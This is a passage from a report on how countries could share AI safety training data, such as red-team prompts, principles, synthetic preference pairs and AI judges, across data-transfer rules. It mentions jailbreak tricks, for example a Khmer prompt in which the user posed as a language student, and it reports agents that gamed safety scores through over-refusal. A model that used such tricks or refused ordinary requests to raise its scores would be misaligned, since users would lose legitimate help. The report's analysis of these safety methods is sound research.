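The developer can learn only a little from the score, though. With 100 secret prompts and a success rate of 30%, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, so a fall to 25% could easily be chance. Over many attempts, the developer might also fit the model to those 100 prompts without making it much safer against others. South Korea would need to save some prompts for a final test.

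Sending part of the text would be more effective where the law allows it. In the nerve-agent conversation, most of the danger may be in the model's answer. The country could delete the answer and send the prompt with a refusal, which would be enough for supervised fine-tuning but not for DPO. This wouldn't help if the prompt contained personal data or secret instructions.

A country could also share the trick used in a restricted attack without revealing what the attacker had asked for. One of the Singapore apps guarded an invented password, "SUNFLOWER", so IMDA could publish a successful Khmer prompt, in which the user posed as a language student, without revealing a real secret. A country could swap the forbidden request for a harmless one, check that the trick still worked, and send that version abroad. Other countries could then train their models to resist the trick. But anyone who obtained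 the harmless version could use the trick for something else.

A few examples may be enough. Guo and colleagues restored damaged refusals with ten, though teaching a model to recognize an unfamiliar attack could take more.

If no version of the text may leave, the country that found the attack could train on it at home and send only the update. If South Korea trained an update on just the 20 fraud records, the rest of its 10,000 records would not dilute their effect. But that update would be easier to trace back to the 20 records than one trained on all 10,000, so the country would have to give up some of the finding's effect on the shared model for secrecy.

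## Sending principles or synthetic data in place of human judgments

A developer may be able to do much of a model's safety training without importing anyone's preference records. A model can use principles written by people to compare answers in place of an annotator, and it can write training examples to replace real conversations. Sending a page of principles across a border is legally much easier than sending records or model updates.

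### Training on a model's own judgments

Anthropic developed the best-known version of this method, constitutional AI, in 2022. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, started with a model that had learned only to be helpful and would answer harmful requests. The training had five steps:

1. The model answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful answer, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi.
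2. The developer picks one of 16 written principles at random and asks the model to criticize its answer in that light, then to rewrite it. Each prompt goes through this four times.
3. The developer fine-tunes a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.
4. The new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A second model, which sees one of the principles, chooses the less harmful answer.
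5. The developer trains a reward model on these choices and on human judgments of helpfulness, and uses it for reinforcement learning.

The label in step 4 is a probability. The second model gives a probability to each option, and the developer rescales the two so that they add up to 1:

$$p = \frac{P(A)}{P(A) + P(B)}$$

If the model gives A a probability of 0.60 and B a probability of 0.15, then $p = 0.80$. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model should score A higher than B by $\log(0.80/0.20) \approx 1.4$ points. When Bai and colleagues had the second model write out its reasoning first, it gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 for every choice, and the final model's answers became more extreme. They fixed this by limiting the label $p$ to between 0.40 and 0.60, which caps the score gap at about 0.4 points.

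Crowdworkers judged the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human judgments of harm. But the comparison was biased towards the new method, because these crowdworkers were told to prefer answers in which the model explained its objections, while the older human judgments had probably rewarded evasive answers.

The method also used a lot of human data. People wrote 42,496 of the 182,831 harmful prompts and supplied 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness. Of the judgments, only those about harm came from a model, but human judgments of harm may be the hardest records to export from a country with localization rules.

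South Korea could write a principle that a model should not help a landlord hide debts from a *jeonse* tenant, and a developer in California could have a model apply it to thousands of machine-written prompts. Bai and colleagues chose their principles ad hoc and recommended that a wider group of people rewrite them and adapt them to the place where the model will be used.

A principle contains less detail than the records it replaces. User 417's record had a score for each answer and a comment on what a good answer would include, but a principle would usually give only the verdict.

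### OpenAI's updated Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec is a long, published description of how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it a "formal framework for model behavior." On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganized it around five values. The foundation is faithfulness to what people intend, and the other four are minimizing harm, being honest and transparent, supporting human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the change was made because models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

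OpenAI sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them. Developers direct the model within those boundaries, and users direct it within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A Korean developer could therefore add a rule about *jeonse* fraud, but couldn't permit something that OpenAI forbids everywhere.

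The update also adds a default that models should follow relevant social norms. A model can do this in Seoul only if it has learned what people there consider acceptable, so someone still has to supply that information or check that the model already has it.

凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters, says that OpenAI's current models don't yet fully meet the new Spec and that the company is exploring training methods to help them learn its principles. The report compares this approach to constitutional AI. The Spec describes desired behaviour, so it doesn't show how many human judgments OpenAI still trains on.

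In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Countries that sent principles abroad could easily make the same mistake. Almost any model would see that it shouldn't forge a *jeonse* contract. It is harder to decide how much to tell a worried tenant who asks how landlords usually hide their debts, because a dishonest landlord could ask the same question. Koreans who know the scam would have to write examples like this one.

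### AI agents that design the safety training

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise the training itself. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, revealing private information and vulnerability to jailbreaks, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, five agents read the literature, proposed methods, trained the model for about 30 minutes per attempt and tried to raise its scores on several public safety tests.

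The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on tests the agents had never seen. Experienced researchers had also proposed methods for seven of the failures, and on those the agents' best method beat the researchers' best. The researchers couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results, whereas the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure.

The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or to use test data. Of the 1,601 methods they proposed, 94% used data from templates or simple programs, 88% used public datasets and 74% used the target model's own answers. None of these sources required new human judgments or another country's unpublished records.

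The methods still relied on existing human judgments. One of the public datasets was BeaverTails, a human-preference dataset from Ji and colleagues, who also produced PKU-SafeRLHF. All the target models had received instruction training before the agents started. People also chose the ten failures and the tests, and read about 25 examples and 25 model answers from each candidate test to check that it measured the right thing.

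In a separate experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had missed most of its usual alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples from templates and public datasets, the model scored 65% on a safety audit covering the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version. Chen and colleagues note that Llama 2-Chat's developers used over 1.4 million human comparisons. The two dataset sizes aren't directly comparable, because the agent worked on only ten failures and started from a much more capable model that already had some alignment training.

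Chen and colleagues had three teams of agents each work on a single jailbreak test. Their methods typically closed between 24% and 79% of the gap to a perfect score on that test, but each team's best method made almost no difference, on average, on tests the team hadn't seen. A country that wants to stop a model from helping with *jeonse* fraud therefore needs its own test, because progress on public jailbreak tests may not carry over.

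Agents also found that the easiest way to improve safety scores was to make the model refuse more requests. When they worked on all ten failures at once in a 32-billion-parameter model, the top attempt scored 48.0, but Chen and colleagues rejected it for over-refusal. The best acceptable attempt scored 21.6. An AI judge decided which refusals were excessive, so it could have missed excessive refusals of requests that are normal in one country but unusual elsewhere.

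The agents' best privacy method, developed on other privacy tests, also improved the model's score on an unseen test about the GDPR, which offers some hope for local rules. But the GDPR is one of the most widely discussed laws in the world, so the model's training data probably already covered it well. The same method might do little for a Thai regulation that few people have written about in English.

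Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents have nothing to work towards when a failure is too new or rare to have a test. They suggest building a tool that turns a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test. South Korea could run such a tool within its borders on its 20 fraud records and send only the scores abroad, though nobody has shown that the tool would work.

A test can also give false confidence. Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that when people can't easily check automated alignment research, it could contain systematic errors that neither they nor AI agents notice. A foreign developer who can't read Korean would have a similar problem checking a Korean safety test written by an AI agent.

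### POPri: clients score synthetic text

Synthetic data can also carry information from private records. In POPri, a method that Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Private Federated Learning using Preference-Optimized Synthetic Data*, a server learns to write text that resembles the clients' text without seeing it. Each round works as follows:

1. A language model on the server writes ten short passages for each of 1,800 prompts. The server sends every client an embedding of each passage, which is a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
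2. Each client scores each passage by how similar it is, on average, to the client's own text.
3. The client limits the overall size of its scores and adds random noise, for differential privacy. Secure aggregation then gives the server only the combined scores.
4. For each prompt, the server treats the highest-scoring passage as the preferred answer and the fifth-highest as the rejected one, and trains its language model on these pairs with DPO.

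After the last round, the server's model generates a large synthetic dataset, which the developer can use to train other models. Hou and colleagues chose the fifth-ranked passage because the lowest-ranked one was often too different to be informative, and noise could easily swap the top two.

They tested POPri on abstracts of biology papers and on speeches from the US, British and Canadian legislatures. The table shows how often DistilGPT-2, a small model, correctly predicted the next piece of text after each kind of training. The private methods used $\varepsilon = 1$.

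| Training | Biology abstracts | Speeches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6% | 68.4% |
| Federated averaging with noise | 61.7% | 69.2% |
| Older synthetic-data method | 66.3% | 70.4% |
| POPri | 68.6% | 71.3% |
| Real data, no privacy | 72.2% | 74.5% |

POPri closed 69% of the gap between no training and training on the real abstracts, while federated averaging closed 9%. Each POPri client also uploaded only 18,000 numbers per round instead of 82 million. Some of POPri's advantage probably comes from the server's model, LLaMA-3-8B, which is about 100 times the size of DistilGPT-2 and already wrote fluent text.

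Hou and colleagues tested how well models predict text, which is a very different task from refusing harmful requests, and they didn't measure refusals. In POPri, clients score synthetic text by how closely it resembles their own data, whether or not they approve of it. If that data consisted of red-team conversations, the server's model would learn to write more attacks and harmful answers. To use the method for safety training, clients would have to score answers with a reward model trained on local judgments of harm.

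POPri would also fail with ten countries as its clients, because the noise hides each client's entire dataset. With 18,000 passages and the limit on size, a client's typical score is at most about 0.0075, so ten countries' scores for a passage would usually total 0.075 or less. By the formula for a single release, the noise in that total would be about 5. With 50,000 clients, the total could reach about 370, and the noise would matter much less. The clients would therefore have to be individual people or a very large number of small institutions.

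### Synthetic preference pairs

*Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* describes a method closer to safety training, because its output is preference data. Gao and Yang represent each private record as the difference between the embeddings of its preferred and rejected answers. They sort the records into five groups with similar preferences and train a tiny reward model for each group, adding noise at each stage. A public language model then writes five answers to each public prompt. The method picks one of the reward models at random, with probability proportional to its group's size, and uses it to score the answers. The best and worst answers become a new preference pair.

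A country could carry out the steps that use private data at home, then send abroad only the reward models and the table that converts embeddings into the form they use. Each reward model has only 20 adjustable numbers, and the table has about 20,000. A developer abroad could then generate the pairs without receiving any real text.

On the HH dataset at $\varepsilon = 2$, GPT-4o rated the answers of a model trained on synthetic pairs above the dataset's own preferred answers 56.5% of the time. A model trained on the real records with noise scored 37.0%, and one trained on them without noise scored only 38.7%. Synthetic data can hardly contain more information about people's preferences than the records behind it, so much of the gain must come from the public model's better answers. A model trained only to imitate the preferred synthetic answers scored 55.2%.

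A second experiment, on a dataset of conversations with an assistant, shows how much the results depend on that public model. All figures are win rates at $\varepsilon = 4$.

| Model being trained | Real records, with noise | Synthetic pairs written by Qwen3 4B | Synthetic pairs written by Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54.9% | 86.5% | 51.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30.1% | 36.2% | 36.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.8% | 60.3% | 42.3% |

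When Llama wrote the synthetic pairs, they did worse than real records for two of the three models. Using a different writer changed the scores by up to 35 percentage points, while removing the privacy noise from the synthetic method changed them by less than 2. Gao and Yang report that synthetic pairs still did better in other tests where every method used the same prompts or the same writer.

The experiments used only English data and didn't measure refusals. The method could also drop rare harms, because it guarantees privacy by discarding any group with too few records. If 20 fraud records in a set of 10,000 formed their own group, the method would probably discard them, and if they joined a larger group, the other records would outweigh them.

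### Do AI judges agree with local people?

AI feedback can replace local annotators only if the AI's judgments match theirs. Researchers often measure this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the two agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If half the answers are unsafe and the two agree on 92% of all answers, $\kappa$ is 0.84.

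*IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports almost exactly that level of agreement between an AI judge and native speakers who labelled answers safe or unsafe. The scores were 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports a lower average of 0.64 between GPT-4o and 18 bilingual annotators, who checked 3,000 answers. It used four labels, including "refusal" and "ambiguous", so there were more ways to disagree.

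In both tests, the annotators followed the same guidelines as the AI judge, just as Zhao and colleagues gave BabelSafe's annotators the relevant rule. These results suggest that AI can apply a written rule in several languages much as a local person would, but they don't show that it would choose the same rule.

AI judges also disagree with each other. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared several judges across languages and found much stronger agreement on violence than on a category of misuse. Agreement on whether answers in the misuse category were safe was close to chance in every language. A developer who used only one judge for such questions would train the model on that judge's peculiarities.

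### Foreign norms, missing harms and transfer rules

One objection to all these substitutes is that the model writing or judging the answers reflects its maker's norms. Hou and colleagues give the example of a public model that writes only English when some clients' data is in Spanish. Those clients must vote on passages that may all be irrelevant to them, and their votes can make the shared model worse for them. Similarly, if a Chinese model wrote every candidate answer about a protest, a country might have only refusals to choose from.

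A country could use its own sovereign model to write or judge answers, or combine answers from several countries' models. This would widen the choice of models, though many sovereign models are weak at refusing harmful requests. Written principles would also help, but only if the judge follows them, and AI judges' own notions of safety were rigid in the test with arbitrary definitions of safety in sports.

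Harms missing from the model's training data are harder to address. If the data doesn't cover *jeonse* fraud, the model won't generate prompts about it, and a general principle against fraud may not help it identify a disguised request. Once someone notices the scam, local experts can describe it and write a few examples, which takes far less work than collecting thousands of judgments.

Synthetic text can also fall under the rules on data transfers. In Europe, an invented patient who matches a real one in age, town and diagnosis could be a problem. Differential privacy would support the exporter's case there, but it wouldn't help with China's rules on important data. The American rule covers even anonymized health data, so a company selling synthetic health records would be unwise to assume they are exempt.

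Principles that experts write from scratch avoid most of these difficulties, since they don't come from anyone's records. Some would still have to stay secret, because a principle precise enough to block a particular method of making a nerve agent would describe that method.

### What still needs local people

The substitutes cover more of safety training for widely known harms than for local ones.

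| Part of safety training | How far substitutes can cover it | What local people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing openly harmful requests | Mostly, with public data and AI judgments | Test the model in their own language |
| Resisting known jailbreaks | Largely, if the tests are varied | Find attacks that work only in their language |
| Applying a local rule | Often, once someone has written it down | Write the rule and examples of hard cases |
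| Avoiding over-refusal | Partly | Identify requests that are lawful and ordinary there |
| Settling disputed questions | Very little | Decide what the model should do |
| Discovering new local harms | Very little | Report them and supply the first examples |

Local people would also have to check the AI judge, but they wouldn't need to make many judgments. If the judge agreed with them about 80% of the time, 300 randomly chosen answers would be enough to measure that rate to within about 5 percentage points. The answers and judgments could stay in the country, and only the agreement rate would have to leave. Disputed questions and rare harms would need separate samples, because a judge could get nearly all of them wrong without much effect on the overall rate.
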